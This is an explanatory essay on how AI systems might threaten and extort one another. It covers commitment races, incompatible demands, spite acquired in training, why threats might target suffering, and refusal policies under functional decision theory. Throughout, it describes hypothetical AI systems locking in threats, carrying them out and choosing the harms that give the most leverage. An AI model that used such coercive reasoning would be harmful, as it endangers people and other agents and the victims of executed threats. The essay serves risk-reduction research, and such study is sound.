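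A target of extortion cannot rely on the promise that paying will end the matter. If Bob expects Alice to keep coming back for $1,000 until he has nothing left, his first payment only postpones the problem. He may then refuse even though he believes the threat. If Alice has bound herself to the threat, she has to carry it out.

This cause should weaken as AI systems get better at making commitments. Alice could bind herself to make no further demands. Two rivals could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". But intelligence without a means of commitment wouldn't help, since both systems in the $100 example can work out exactly what will happen.

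Wars between people often stay limited because both sides recognise the same stopping places, such as a river or the line between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein worries that AIs and people would share few of these. Two AI systems might be more alike, but they would have no precedents to guide them.

### Indivisible stakes

Rational parties could also fight over something they can't share, such as a throne or a holy site, though Fearon found few convincing cases. States can usually link one dispute to another or compensate each other with money, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. They can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Fearon thought that when states reject such solutions, the cause is usually domestic politics, which he believed would have prevented two princes from alternating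 on the Spanish throne.

Rivals could use a lottery to settle a dispute over something indivisible, but they would have to commit to the result, because the loser may prefer to fight once it knows it has lost. AI systems that could bind themselves beforehand would have little trouble with this. Clifton argues that if rational agents do fight because nothing could compensate the loser, their fight isn't wasteful in Fearon's sense, since no available outcome would have suited both of them better. Demands for money don't raise this difficulty, but a demand that an AI abandon a principle it will not trade for anything might.

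### Incompatible demands

Fearon assumed that if a peaceful settlement exists and nothing prevents the parties from reaching it, they will reach it. But there may be many settlements, and each side prefers a different one. Suppose two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each can eventually verify what the other has done, but verification takes time. By the time they check, their demands add up to 120% and neither can back down.

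Locking in such a demand can be rational. Suppose two systems are dividing a resource worth $100, and each must demand either $60 or $40. If both demand $40, they share the remaining $20 equally and get $50 each. If both demand $60, they clash and destroy the whole resource. A system that thinks there is an 85% chance the other will demand $40 can expect $51 from demanding $60 and only $48.50 from demanding $40. If both systems reason this way, both demand $60 and get nothing.

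The systems could clash even if neither misjudged the other. If each system in this game demanded $60 with a probability of 20%, the other would do equally well with either demand, so neither could gain by changing its strategy. They would still clash 4% of the time, when both demanded $60.

The same thing happens if Alice sets her button to go off unless Bob pays, while Bob, who doesn't know this, makes it impossible for himself to pay. Each commitment makes sense against an opponent who is still free to choose. Some of the 40 refusers in the earlier example may have become refusers this way.

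Clifton sees clashes between demands as the cause of conflict that better commitment and disclosure can't eliminate. Even if two systems can inspect each other well, each sometimes has to commit before it knows what the other will do, and stronger commitments make a clash harder to undo. Conditional commitments could help. For example, two systems could agree to try a second method of bargaining if their demands conflict, and a third if the second fails. Safe Pareto improvements could also help by making bargaining failures less harmful without requiring either side to give way.

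Experiments by researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk suggest that training systems to cooperate doesn't guarantee that they will settle on the same agreement. The researchers tested a learning algorithm called LOLA in two simple repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious good outcome. In the other game, two players want to coordinate, but each prefers a different way of doing it. The researchers paired players from separate training runs to imitate systems from different developers. These pairs often reached outcomes that were worse for both players in the second game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. The games were tiny and the learners simple, so the results show only that the problem can arise, not how often advanced systems would face it.

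### Commitment races

In the example of the two demands, verification took time and both systems happened to commit during the delay. They may also have a reason to hurry, since whichever of Alice and Bob visibly commits first gets the better outcome. In a commitment race, each party tries to bind itself first so that the others must adapt.

The race is most tempting for agents that consider only the future consequences of their choices and ignore how those choices came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if that is now its best option, even if the threatener created the danger to make it give in. It is also willing to create such dangers for others when it would benefit. Concern for its reputation may restrain it in ordinary dealings, but less so when the stakes are high enough.

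Learning more usually helps a decision-maker, but here it can weaken a bargaining position. If Bob spends a week studying the situation, he may discover that Alice has already bound herself, and from then on every sensible option involves paying. Had he stayed ignorant and committed to refusal, she would have had to adapt to him. Alice doesn't always need to act first to gain this advantage. If Bob can predict on Monday that she will bind herself on Friday, he already has reason to adapt to her decision.

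Agents that hurry for this reason will know less when they commit, and they may commit to something they would later recognise as a mistake. Suppose two AI systems each resolve to punish any rival that demands more than a fair share. They have $100 to divide, but A has no use for more than $50. A defines fairness by John Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. This gives each system $50. B uses Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. A could have gained at most $50 and B at most $100, so A gets about $33 and B about $67. Each therefore sees the other as demanding too much, and has already committed to punishing it. A little more thought might have led both to plan for honest disagreements about fairness, but each believed it could not risk the delay.

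Early aggression has drawbacks that should slow the race to commit first. It benefits the aggressor only if the other side adapts. People often resist bullies even when doing so hurts them, and AI systems may acquire similar habits from training or from human examples. If many agents behaved this way, a hasty, greedy commitment would lead to a fight. An agent might also keep thinking about bargaining in general while avoiding information about what particular rivals have done, which would let it improve its plans without giving up the advantage of moving first.

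Researchers disagree about whether a superintelligence would find a way to avoid commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally proposed that an agent could resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still hoped the method could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

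Greater intelligence should help systems see the danger and design better commitments, but it may come too late. An AI system might bind itself while it is still inexperienced, or its developers might fix its bargaining rules before anyone has thought them through. A wiser successor would then inherit commitments that it couldn't undo. Clifton suggests preparing instructions for human overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage. The aim would be for early systems to avoid locking in catastrophic commitments, even if no one has solved the theory of bargaining.

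### Carrying out a threat for the audience

A threatener who has not bound herself may still carry out a threat to convince other targets that she is serious. Suppose Bob has refused and Alice is free to drop the matter, but ten more targets are watching. If she backs down, none of them will pay her. If she presses the button, she can expect an average of $400 from each, as in the example with 40 refusers. Pressing costs her $500 and protects $4,000 in expected income, so she presses.

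Bob also has to consider who is watching, because paying can invite further threats. If he expects his first payment to lead to nine more demands for $1,000, paying will eventually cost him as much as losing everything now. Concerns about people outside the dispute can therefore give both sides good reasons to stand firm, and this leads to the harm.

This reasoning assumes that more targets will follow. If everyone knew that the tenth target was the last, Alice would gain nothing by punishing the tenth for refusing. The tenth would know this and refuse, so punishing the ninth would be useless too, and the same argument applies to every earlier target. Reputation can still matter if nobody knows when the series will end, or if the targets suspect that Alice might punish them even at a loss. It matters less if a bad reputation loses her more in trade than fear brings in.

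Greater intelligence alone would not remove this motive, but transparency might. If other systems could inspect Alice and see exactly what she would do, they would not need to judge her by her past behaviour, and they would learn nothing from her pressing the button. If advanced systems remain opaque to one another, past behaviour may be their best evidence of what others will do, and a threatener would still have reason to carry out its threats.

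### Several threateners and several targets

A target may be willing to pay but unable to satisfy everyone. Suppose Bob has $10,000 and eleven threateners each demand $1,000, each with a device that will destroy everything he owns if he doesn't pay. He can pay only ten of them, so he might as well pay none, and if all eleven have bound themselves to carry out their threats, they will do so. Conflicting demands can have the same effect with only two threateners, if one demands that he do something and the other that he not do it.

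*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a "threat auction", in which rival extortionists try to outbid each other by threatening the same target with greater and greater harm. Since the target can't give in to all of them, the extortionists would probably carry out some of their threats. But Baumann doubts that such auctions would work well. When many extortionists make demands, giving in means conceding more, so the target has more reason to refuse them all as a general policy. A threatener who foresaw this would look for a target facing fewer threats.

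The doubt is reasonable if threateners know about one another. But if eleven threateners commit to their threats in secret, each could believe that Bob faces only one demand, so none would have reason to hold back. This is another case of incompatible commitments, this time because the threateners fail to coordinate with one another. More intelligent threateners would be better at anticipating rivals, but they would still need a way to observe those rivals or agree on who may approach a target.

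A threat may also be carried out because it has several targets. Baumann imagines that Alice's button would destroy $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If she asks each for $100 and threatens to press the button unless all ten pay, one person might hold out in the hope that she will settle for $900. If she has committed to accepting only the full amount, she presses the button, and the nine who paid lose the rest of their money anyway. Baumann suggests that this risk might make people less willing to pay and so make extortion less attractive, but he isn't confident that splitting up would protect a target.

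### Spite

So far, Alice has cared only about her own money. Spite, a preference for others' losses, makes threats cheaper to carry out. Suppose she values every dollar that Bob loses as much as three cents of her own. Destroying his $10,000 is then worth $300 to her, which reduces her net cost of pressing the button to $200. Bob's surrender also becomes slightly more attractive, at $1,030. She would now make the threat if she thought it had a 16% chance of success, instead of one third. A threatener who accepts a lower chance of success will have more failed threats to carry out.

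At five cents per dollar, she breaks even by pressing the button. Above that, she would press it even without making a demand, and Bob would believe her without any commitment. Destruction would then be her default, so a proposal to spare him for $1,000 would leave him better off than if she had never approached him. The usual test would class that proposal as an offer rather than a threat, which makes the test awkward for agents that enjoy doing harm.

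Clifton considers pure spite an unlikely extreme, in which an agent acts as if its only aim were to make another worse off. He worries more about milder spite because it leaves fewer settlements that an agent prefers to conflict, which makes every other cause of conflict more dangerous. He also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept anything but their preferred settlement. If two such agents preferred different settlements, they would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither had chosen to commit.

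Such preferences could come from training. If developers keep the systems that do best relative to their opponents, a system can succeed by giving up one point to make a rival lose five. Evolutionary theorists have offered similar explanations for spite in animals and people. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists other ways a desire to harm others might have helped our ancestors. For example, it might have led them to punish those who departed from a preferred arrangement, or shown that they were willing to accept losses in a dispute. The Center suggests that the closest parallel in AI may be training in which many systems learn by competing with one another.

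AI systems might also learn spite from people by mistake. Human negotiators often assume that whatever one side gains, the other must lose, even when both could do better. Clifton points out that a system trying to infer human values could misread this error as a desire to see the other side lose. A more intelligent system would be less likely to make the mistake, but a system that had already acquired a preference for harm would have no reason to abandon it as it became more intelligent, and would become better at satisfying it.

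Developers could remove some of the pressure by changing how they score systems in training, though Clifton notes that they would have to do this without making the systems less competitive. It is not known how often training produces such preferences. The Center on Long-Term Risk also leaves open how a system could come to want the kind of harm that involves vast losses of welfare.

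## Why the threatened outcome might be suffering

An AI system can threaten to cause suffering without spite. If it does not care which harm it threatens, it has reason to choose whichever puts the most pressure on the target while setting back its own goals the least. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), makes a similar point about AI systems in general, that a powerful system might create suffering on a vast scale because this served some other goal, even if it had no wish to cause suffering.

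### The harm with the most leverage

An indifferent threatener should choose the available harm that its target disvalues most relative to the threatener's own loss. Baumann's ratio *t* measures this for a single threat.

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that each unit of resources the threatener uses creates 4 units of disvalue for the target if it goes to destroying property and 40 if it goes to creating suffering. The threatener can use 5 units of resources, and the target thinks there is a 50% chance that the threatener would carry out the threat.

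| | Destroying property | Creating suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of carrying out the threat | 5 | 5 |
| Disvalue for the target | 20 | 200 |
| Most the target would concede | 10 | 100 |

The same budget therefore supports a demand ten times as large.

If a target has only 8 units to give instead of 100, the threatener can demand 8 and spend less on the threat. It needs to threaten slightly more than 16 units of disvalue, which would cost it about 4 units through property or about 0.4 through suffering. If commitment is free, the property threat breaks even at a 33% chance of success, and the suffering threat at about 5%. By threatening suffering, the threatener could make a small profit even if 19 targets in 20 refused, and it would carry out 19 threats for every concession. A more efficient harm can therefore lead to more executed threats as well as larger demands.

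Eliezer Yudkowsky reached the same rule in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) while considering how to design a safe AI. Suppose developers give an AI a complete account of what people value, but can't be sure that it would resist extortion. The most effective threat against it is then the worst possible outcome by those values, which could make that outcome more likely. Baumann imagines a similar case, in which an AI controls economic resources and infers human preferences from what people do. A rival that wanted those resources might threaten "the most effective violations" of the preferences. Both arguments are based on incentives, and neither includes an estimate of the resources needed to inflict different harms.

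A threatener could also threaten to destroy or withhold something good. In a footnote to their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill say they find these possibilities less concerning. Leaving aside the law and other considerations, they think a threat to cause a specific harm generally gives more leverage than a threat to destroy or withhold enough good to compensate for it, given the same personal sacrifice. They add that the law today offers far less protection against threats not to do a great deal of good.

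They do not give figures for this comparison, but it might hold because Alice can destroy no more than Bob has, while the harm she can create is limited only by her own resources.

### A target that cares

Suffering works as a threat only against an agent that cares about it and has something to concede. An agent that wants only paperclips would not give up any of them to prevent suffering, so a rival would have to threaten its paperclips instead. If neither of two AI systems cared about suffering, neither would have reason to threaten the other with it.

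This condition rules out many conflicts between AI systems with strange goals. It leaves those in which at least one party is a person or group that cares about suffering, or an AI system that acts on such concerns. So the danger may be greatest if some developers succeed in giving their systems human values and others do not.

A threatener chooses its threat based on what it believes about its target. Baumann points out that if a threatener wrongly believed its target had a certain goal, it would still aim at that goal. Even an undeserved reputation for compassion could therefore attract threats.

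Because the threats that work against an agent depend on its values, Yudkowsky suggested that developers of early systems avoid giving them a full account of human values, especially of outcomes that people consider worse than death. People who label examples for such a system could give death and everything worse the same label. The system could not then single out the worst outcome, so a threat to bring it about would influence the system no more than a threat to kill. A threatener would have less leverage over the system but could still take the threat to the people it serves. The system would also have no reason to prefer death if it had to choose between death and a worse fate.

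Compassionate agents with resources may therefore attract threats of suffering because they are compassionate. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she wants for purposes he does not value at all. If he refuses, she may harm the animals, and if he complies, he loses resources he could have used for something good. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

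Alice would gain nothing from mistreating the animals if Bob didn't care about them, so they are in danger only because he does. For the same reason, Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, spreading one's values may make extortionists more likely to target those values instead of someone else's. He does not know whether this outweighs the benefit of having fewer threateners who are indifferent to those values.

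### How much value executed threats could destroy

Suppose a civilisation uses 99% of its resources well, and each 1% produces one unit of good. The remaining 1% goes to carrying out threats, and the harm this causes weighs 100 times as much as the good the same resources would have produced. The total is 99 − 100 = −1, so the future is slightly worse than nothing even though almost everything has gone well.

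The result depends heavily on that weight. If bads and goods weigh the same, the total is 99 − 1 = 98, compared with 100 if nobody had executed a threat. In general, if executed threats take *x*% of resources and their bads have weight *w*, the total is

100 − *x*·(1 + *w*).

| Share of resources spent on executed threats | Bads weigh the same | Bads weigh 10 times as much | Bads weigh 100 times as much |
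|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8 | 98.9 | 89.9 |
| 1% | 98 | 89 | −1 |
| 10% | 80 | −10 | −910 |
| 25% | 50 | −175 | −2,425 |

Someone might give bads a high weight for moral or practical reasons. On some moral views, reducing intense suffering matters much more than creating good things. DiGiovanni also describes views on which preventing some forms of suffering always comes first, so no finite weight is high enough. But someone who considers equal amounts of happiness and suffering equally important could still use a high weight if the same resources can produce much more suffering than happiness. Nobody knows whether advanced technology would make this true.

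The formula also assumes that value has no upper limit and that each further unit counts as much as the last. Many people instead think that value is bounded and approaches a ceiling as good things accumulate. They may think, for example, that a flourishing civilisation in one solar system already achieves most of what matters, and that filling distant galaxies with more of the same would add little.

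Anyone who believes in a ceiling on value has to decide how to count a future that contains both goods and bads. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the ceiling to the result. Separate aggregation values goods and bads on separate scales and then adds the two values. The choice between them makes an enormous difference in a large civilisation.

Suppose that *g* units of good are worth 100·*g*/(*g* + 10). Ten units are worth 50, and the value approaches 100 as *g* grows. Bads follow the same scale in reverse, approaching −100. Suppose a future contains 1,000,000 units of good and 10,000 units of bad. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the scale, which leaves 990,000 units of good, worth almost exactly 100. Separate aggregation applies the scale to each before adding them, so the goods are worth almost 100, the bads are worth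 −99.9, and the total is about 0.1. The bads are only 1% as large as the goods, but they cancel nearly all the value because both are already close to their limits.

Moorhouse and MacAskill make the point with an even smaller proportion of bad things. They imagine a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, with only one part in 10²² of it bad, which is still one star system of bad things. If one good star system is enough to get at least halfway to the ceiling, one bad star system is enough to get at least halfway to the floor. This future therefore achieves at most half of the possible value.

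*Convergence and Compromise* uses these distinctions to ask whether bargaining between groups would lead to a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the value possible. It assumes that executed threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

| Ceiling on value | Counting of goods and bads | Weight of bads | Prospect of a mostly great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Jointly | Not much heavier | Likely |
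| Yes | Jointly | Much heavier | Unlikely |
| Yes | Separately, with a floor at least as far from zero as the ceiling | Any | Unlikely, with a total of zero at best |
| Yes | Separately, with no floor or a very low one | Any | Unlikely, and the future is probably worse than nothing |
| No | Simple sum | Not much heavier | Uncertain |
| No | Simple sum | Much heavier | Unlikely |

The fifth row is uncertain mostly because groups that want ever more resources have poor prospects for trade with each other, which could keep the future from being mostly great even without threats. But for the views with an upper limit on value, preventing threats would be enough to make a mostly great future look attainable.

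Only the view in the first row allows much confidence despite executed threats, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that view for reasons unrelated to extortion. They call one problem "scale tipping". If a million galaxies of bads exactly cancel some larger number of galaxies of goods, adding a single pleasant solar system would raise the whole future from worthless to mostly great. The view also needs its ceiling to apply to the difference our civilisation makes. If the ceiling applied to the whole universe, and the universe contained a vast number of other civilisations, ours would affect the total so little that each extra unit of good would count about as much as the last, and in practice there would be no ceiling.

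They also find a floor on disvalue hard to accept. Near such a floor, a person who counted goods and bads separately would approve of vast additional suffering for the sake of a few good things. This leaves separate aggregation without a floor as perhaps the least implausible bounded view, and it is one of the views most sensitive to threats. It also fits what DiGiovanni describes as a common intuition that each additional happy life adds less value as the number of happy lives grows, but that one more miserable life is just as bad however many there already are.

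Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people who are unsure which view is correct should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even at some cost. This follows if a meaningful fraction of resources is spent on executed threats, but they do not estimate that fraction. In the table of weights, reducing the fraction from 1% to 0.1% changes a future slightly worse than nothing into one with 90% of its possible value. MacAskill's optimism depends on setting this question aside. In his summary for Forethought, he judges that the prospect of moral agreement and trade makes the future's expected value comfortably more than 1% of the best possible, "at least when putting s-risks to the side".

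### Whether another threat would be cheaper

Almost any agent needs to survive and keep its resources to achieve its goals, so a threat against these would work even if the threatener didn't know what the target ultimately cares about. It might also take fewer resources than a threat to create suffering. If it gave more leverage for the resources used, the selection rule would favour it, and the argument that threateners would choose suffering would fail.

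But threats against resources and survival can support only limited demands. Bob would never pay more than $10,000 to save his $10,000. If he believes that some outcomes are worse than his own ruin, he might hand over everything to prevent one of them. So a threatener might threaten suffering to make demands that no threat to property could support, even if threats to property take fewer resources. The argument still holds for the largest demands, but threatening suffering may have no advantage in ordinary disputes over resources.

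### Whether everyone would retaliate

A threat to destroy paperclips matters only to agents that want paperclips. Many agents may object to suffering, however, and they could join together to punish anyone who threatened to create it. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, says that people with virtually any moral view can agree that reducing s-risks is valuable, all else being equal. In the example with 4 and 40 units, threatening suffering would lose its advantage if the threatener's expected loss from retaliation were 9 further units for every unit it used on the threat.

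However, all else would not be equal, because each agent that joined in the punishment would have to give something up and might prefer to leave the task to others. The agreement also concerns human moral views, and AI systems with other goals may not share it.

Many people would act to stop mass cruelty to humans, but fewer might do so for animals, and fewer still for minds that exist only as software. Baumann observes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that opposing extortion as such also protects unusual values, while opposing a particular outcome protects only what most agents already care about. Joint retaliation therefore works well against threats that almost everyone abhors, but poorly when only a conscientious minority cares about the victims, as in the case of Bob and the animals.

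### Whether the threatener would care too

The selection rule assumes that the threatener is indifferent to the harm. A threatener that also dislikes suffering loses more by carrying out the threat. Suppose it dislikes the suffering a tenth as strongly as the target does. If spending one unit creates 40 units of disvalue for the target, it also creates 4 for the threatener, which therefore loses 5 units in total. The threatener gets 8 units of leverage for each unit it loses, still twice as much as it would get by threatening property. Threatening suffering gives less leverage than threatening property only if the threatener dislikes the suffering more than 22.5% as strongly as the target does.

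Mild compassion might not be enough to stop an agent from threatening to cause suffering, especially if it expects its target to give in and so expects to cause no harm. Agents without any compassion lose the least by making such threats, and they are the most likely to try.

A reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether greater intelligence would correct this. If there are moral truths, highly intelligent agents should become better at judging how confident to be in their moral views, so fewer might make such threats by mistake. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *Convergence and Compromise* that an agent could learn the correct morality and not be motivated to follow it, or avoid learning it because the conclusions would be unwelcome. If there are no moral truths, they see even less reason for different agents to reach the same values. One powerful agent that remained indifferent would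 be enough to make the threats possible.

### Whether the victims could suffer

If the victims were digital minds, they might be unable to suffer. DiGiovanni notes that such minds might be able to suffer according to some theories of consciousness, but that philosophers disagree. A target that was sure the victims could not suffer would ignore the threat.

An unsure target might not. In the example, a target that thought there was a 20% chance that the minds could suffer would count the harm as 8 units instead of 40. Threatening the minds would still give the threatener more leverage than threatening property, as long as the target's estimate stayed above 10%. *The Interests of Digital Minds* compares ignoring this uncertainty to fumigating a building after hearing what might be a knock from inside. It recommends precautions, especially easy and inexpensive ones, when we do not know whether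 "somebody is at home" in a digital mind.

The possibility that digital minds are conscious may justify minor precautions, but meeting an extortionist's demand is not a minor precaution. That possibility therefore does not show that a conscientious target should give in, though it does explain why the target might feel some pressure without proof that the minds are conscious. Doubts about digital minds would not remove the pressure entirely, because an extortionist could threaten to harm animals instead, and few people doubt that animals can suffer.

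A threat can give the threatener leverage even when the target is unsure whether the threatened minds can suffer. If they turned out to be incapable of suffering, carrying out the threat would hurt nobody, but a target that had given in to protect them would still have lost its resources.

### Losses without execution

Even if targets always gave in and no threat was ever carried out, extortion could move resources away from the agents who would use them best. Forethought's essay suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others. Such people would then make concessions without demanding any in return, and could lose most of their resources.

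Suppose a conscientious group and an indifferent rival each hold 50 units of resources. The rival repeatedly threatens something the group cannot bear, and each time the group gives the rival a tenth of what it has left. The group loses more than half of its resources in seven rounds. After ten rounds, it has about 17 units and the rival has about 83. The group also uses part of what remains to protect itself, while the rival can use its gains to prepare further threats.

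How bad this would be again depends on the moral view. If value has no ceiling, the group has lost almost two-thirds of the good it could have done. If goods and bads count equally, this is a much greater loss than the two units out of 100 in the earlier example of executed threats. If value has a low ceiling, 17 units may be enough for most of what the group wants, and an executed threat would be the greater danger. A group that refuses every demand keeps its resources, but if the threatener has already committed to carrying out its threat, the victims will suffer when the group refuses.

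## The view that agents who refuse threats will not receive them

Once Alice has committed to her threat, Bob does better to pay, because he loses $1,000 by paying and $10,000 by refusing. But she made the threat because she expected him to pay. If she had known that he never pays, she would have had nothing to gain from threatening him, and he would have kept all his money. A refusal policy is a rule of not giving in to threats, or of giving in so rarely that threats are not worth making. Some researchers expect capable AI systems to adopt refusal policies and to foresee that their rivals will do the same. If these researchers are right, such systems would rarely threaten each other.

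### Choosing a policy instead of an act

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates the idea with a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She can perfectly predict whether he will pay, and she starts the program only if she predicts that he will. He then receives her letter and has to decide whether to pay.

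Under causal decision theory, the most popular account among philosophers, an agent compares what each act would cause. The program is already running, so the target will lose $1,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he refuses, and he pays. The blackmailer chose him because she foresaw this, and she would have left him alone if he were the kind of agent that refuses.

Under functional decision theory, the agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer. This matters when something else depends on the same procedure. If two working calculators add the same numbers, their answers match even though neither affects the other, so anyone who imagines a different answer on one should imagine it on both. Similarly, an accurate prediction of the target depends on how the target reasons. When he imagines refusing, he should also imagine that the blackmailer predicted his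 refusal and never started the program. He prefers that outcome, so his policy is to refuse.

An agent also has to avoid paying merely because payment would be evidence of something good. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor writes to her only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or it has termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be strong evidence that the house has no termites, so an evidential agent pays. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites, and agents that follow causal or functional decision theory refuse.

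*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, recommends that agents choose whole policies, which specify an action for everything the agent might observe. An agent is called updateless if it chooses its policy without taking account of what it has observed. An updateless Bob would decide how to respond to threats as if he didn't yet know whether he would receive one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to such a policy in advance, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had made that commitment. An agent that did this would not need to foresee every threat and commit in advance to refusing each one.

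They also give a reason to expect capable agents to end up reasoning this way. A causal agent that foresaw problems like mechanical blackmail would want to change how it made future decisions, because it would be better off. Mikhail Samin, another defender of refusal policies, thinks training will probably favour decision methods that win. DiGiovanni, a critic of the view, is less sure. He points to research in which some learning algorithms come to behave like causal agents in problems where the two approaches differ.

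An updateless agent might even refrain from making threats. Baumann suggests in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that it could reason as if it didn't know whether it would be the threatener or the target. If its decision were closely linked to those of other agents, a policy of extortion would then give it an equal chance of gaining $1,000 and losing $1,000. The agent would expect to lose from this policy if committing to a threat cost anything or if the threat might be carried out.

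### When the threatener predicts badly

Suppose Alice predicts correctly 99% of the time and threatens only people she expects to pay. If Bob's policy is to refuse, she threatens him by mistake 1% of the time and he loses $100 on average. If his policy is to pay, she threatens him 99% of the time and he loses $990. Refusal is the better policy as long as she is right more than 91% of the time. If the threatened harm is *h* and the demand is *d*, her accuracy has to be greater than

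*h* / (*h* + *d*).

In mechanical blackmail, refusing is better than paying only if the blackmailer predicts the agent's response with more than 99.9% accuracy. When the threatened harm is enormous and the demand is modest, an agent therefore benefits from refusing only if its rivals can predict it almost perfectly.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the recommendation to refuse, even when the predictor is very reliable. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who is certain never to face blackmail again. Schwarz thinks this person should obviously pay, because refusing can't undo blackmail that has already happened. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision procedure by how well the agents that use it tend to do, whereas Schwarz compares the options the person still has. He concedes that neither side can prove its case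 from neutral premises.

He also doubts that functional agents always do better, since someone might set out to punish agents for following that theory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. They also lack a satisfactory account of how an agent should reason about what would follow if its own procedure gave a different answer from the one it gives, which is like asking what would follow if a correct sum had come out differently.

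But refusal policies don't depend on functional decision theory being correct. Schwarz observes that blackmailers would also avoid a causal agent with a vengeful streak. If Bob's pride made submission feel worse than losing $9,000, refusing would be his best choice even after the threat. A causal agent without such pride could bind itself to refuse in advance. So AI systems could come to refuse threats in several ways. It is harder to say whether this would stop others from threatening them.

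### How many targets have to refuse

In the example with 100 targets, 40 had bound themselves to refuse, and Alice threatened everyone anyway. She needs more than a one-third chance of success to profit from a threat, so threatening everyone loses money once more than two thirds of the targets refuse. With 67 refusers, she would collect $33,000 and spend $33,500 on carrying out failed threats. She would then leave all 100 alone, including the 33 who would have paid.

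Because those 33 are protected without refusing, each target has a reason to let the others refuse instead. If Alice can't see Bob's policy, his refusal barely affects her decision, but he loses $10,000 if she threatens him. Functional decision theory helps most when the targets all reason in the same way, because Bob can then treat his decision as settling what everyone does.

The cheaper a threat is, the more targets must refuse in order to deter it. If pressing the button cost Alice only $50, her threats would be profitable even with a 5% chance of success, so more than 95 of the 100 targets would have to refuse.

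### Giving in some of the time

A target can discourage threats without refusing every one. Samin recommends giving in at random, with a probability just low enough that the threatener would have done better not to make the threat. If Bob pays 30% of the time, Alice gains $300 on average from payments and loses $350 from carrying out the threats he refuses:

0.3 · $1,000 − 0.7 · $500 = −$50.

She therefore has no reason to threaten him if she knows his policy. If she threatens him anyway, he loses $7,300 on average, compared with $10,000 if he always refused.

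The advantage over outright refusal depends on how much the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. The table shows the rate at which Alice breaks even, so Bob has to stay slightly below it.

| Cost to Alice of pressing | Rate of paying at which she breaks even | Bob's average loss if she threatens him anyway |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 4.8% | $9,570 |
| $500 | 33.3% | $7,000 |
| $5,000 | 83.3% | $2,500 |

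When carrying out a threat would badly hurt the threatener, the target can give in most of the time and the threatener will still gain nothing on average by threatening. Samin's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. He supposes that a crash is worth −100 to each, that a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and that the one who swerves gets −1. If they tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would get 2 on average. If one driver instead commits to going straight, the other can swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then gets 0.97 · 5 − 0.03 · 100 = 1.85 on average, less than the coin toss would have given.

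The policy is much less effective against threats that take few resources to carry out. In the earlier example, a threat of suffering broke even at about a 5% chance of success, so the target would have to refuse more than 19 times in 20 to deter it. If suffering is unusually easy to inflict, as that example assumed, targets would have to refuse most often in the cases where carrying out the threat does the most harm.

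Yudkowsky proposed a matching rule for unfair offers. Suppose one player proposes how to divide $10, the other accepts or rejects the split, and both get nothing if she rejects it. If she considers $5 each fair but is offered $4, she should accept slightly less than five sixths of the time. The proposer keeps $6 when she accepts, so he gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to offer an even split. If he offers her $1 and keeps $9, she should accept slightly less than five ninths of the time. She still gets something from most unfair offers, and a proposer who made an honest mistake about fairness loses little.

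A proposer can exploit this rule by making repeated offers. He could offer $1, then $5 if the other player rejects it. He would keep $9 about five ninths of the time and $5 otherwise, which averages about $7.20. The other player can prevent this by refusing to consider a second offer, but then she also loses the chance to accept a better offer made for a good reason, such as new information about what the goods are worth.

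### Unknown costs

To choose correctly how often to pay, a target has to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. Suppose Bob pays 30% of the time because he thinks carrying out the threat costs Alice $500, but it really costs her $200. She then gains $160 on average from threatening him. Threateners would therefore have reason to exaggerate their costs so that targets pay more often.

Samin answers that a target who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs should simply refuse. A target with some information can choose a rate of paying low enough to be confident that the threat is unprofitable. This caution protects the policy but leads to more executed threats, because it always lowers the rate. The threatener must also be able to verify the rate. Once a threat arrives, Bob would prefer to pay every time, so Alice has reason to doubt his claim that he will pay only 30% of the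 time.

### Threateners that commit first

In Samin's view, Alice gains nothing by committing before Bob has thought about the matter, because Bob can still respond as he would have if he had chosen his policy first. She would therefore do better not to commit early.

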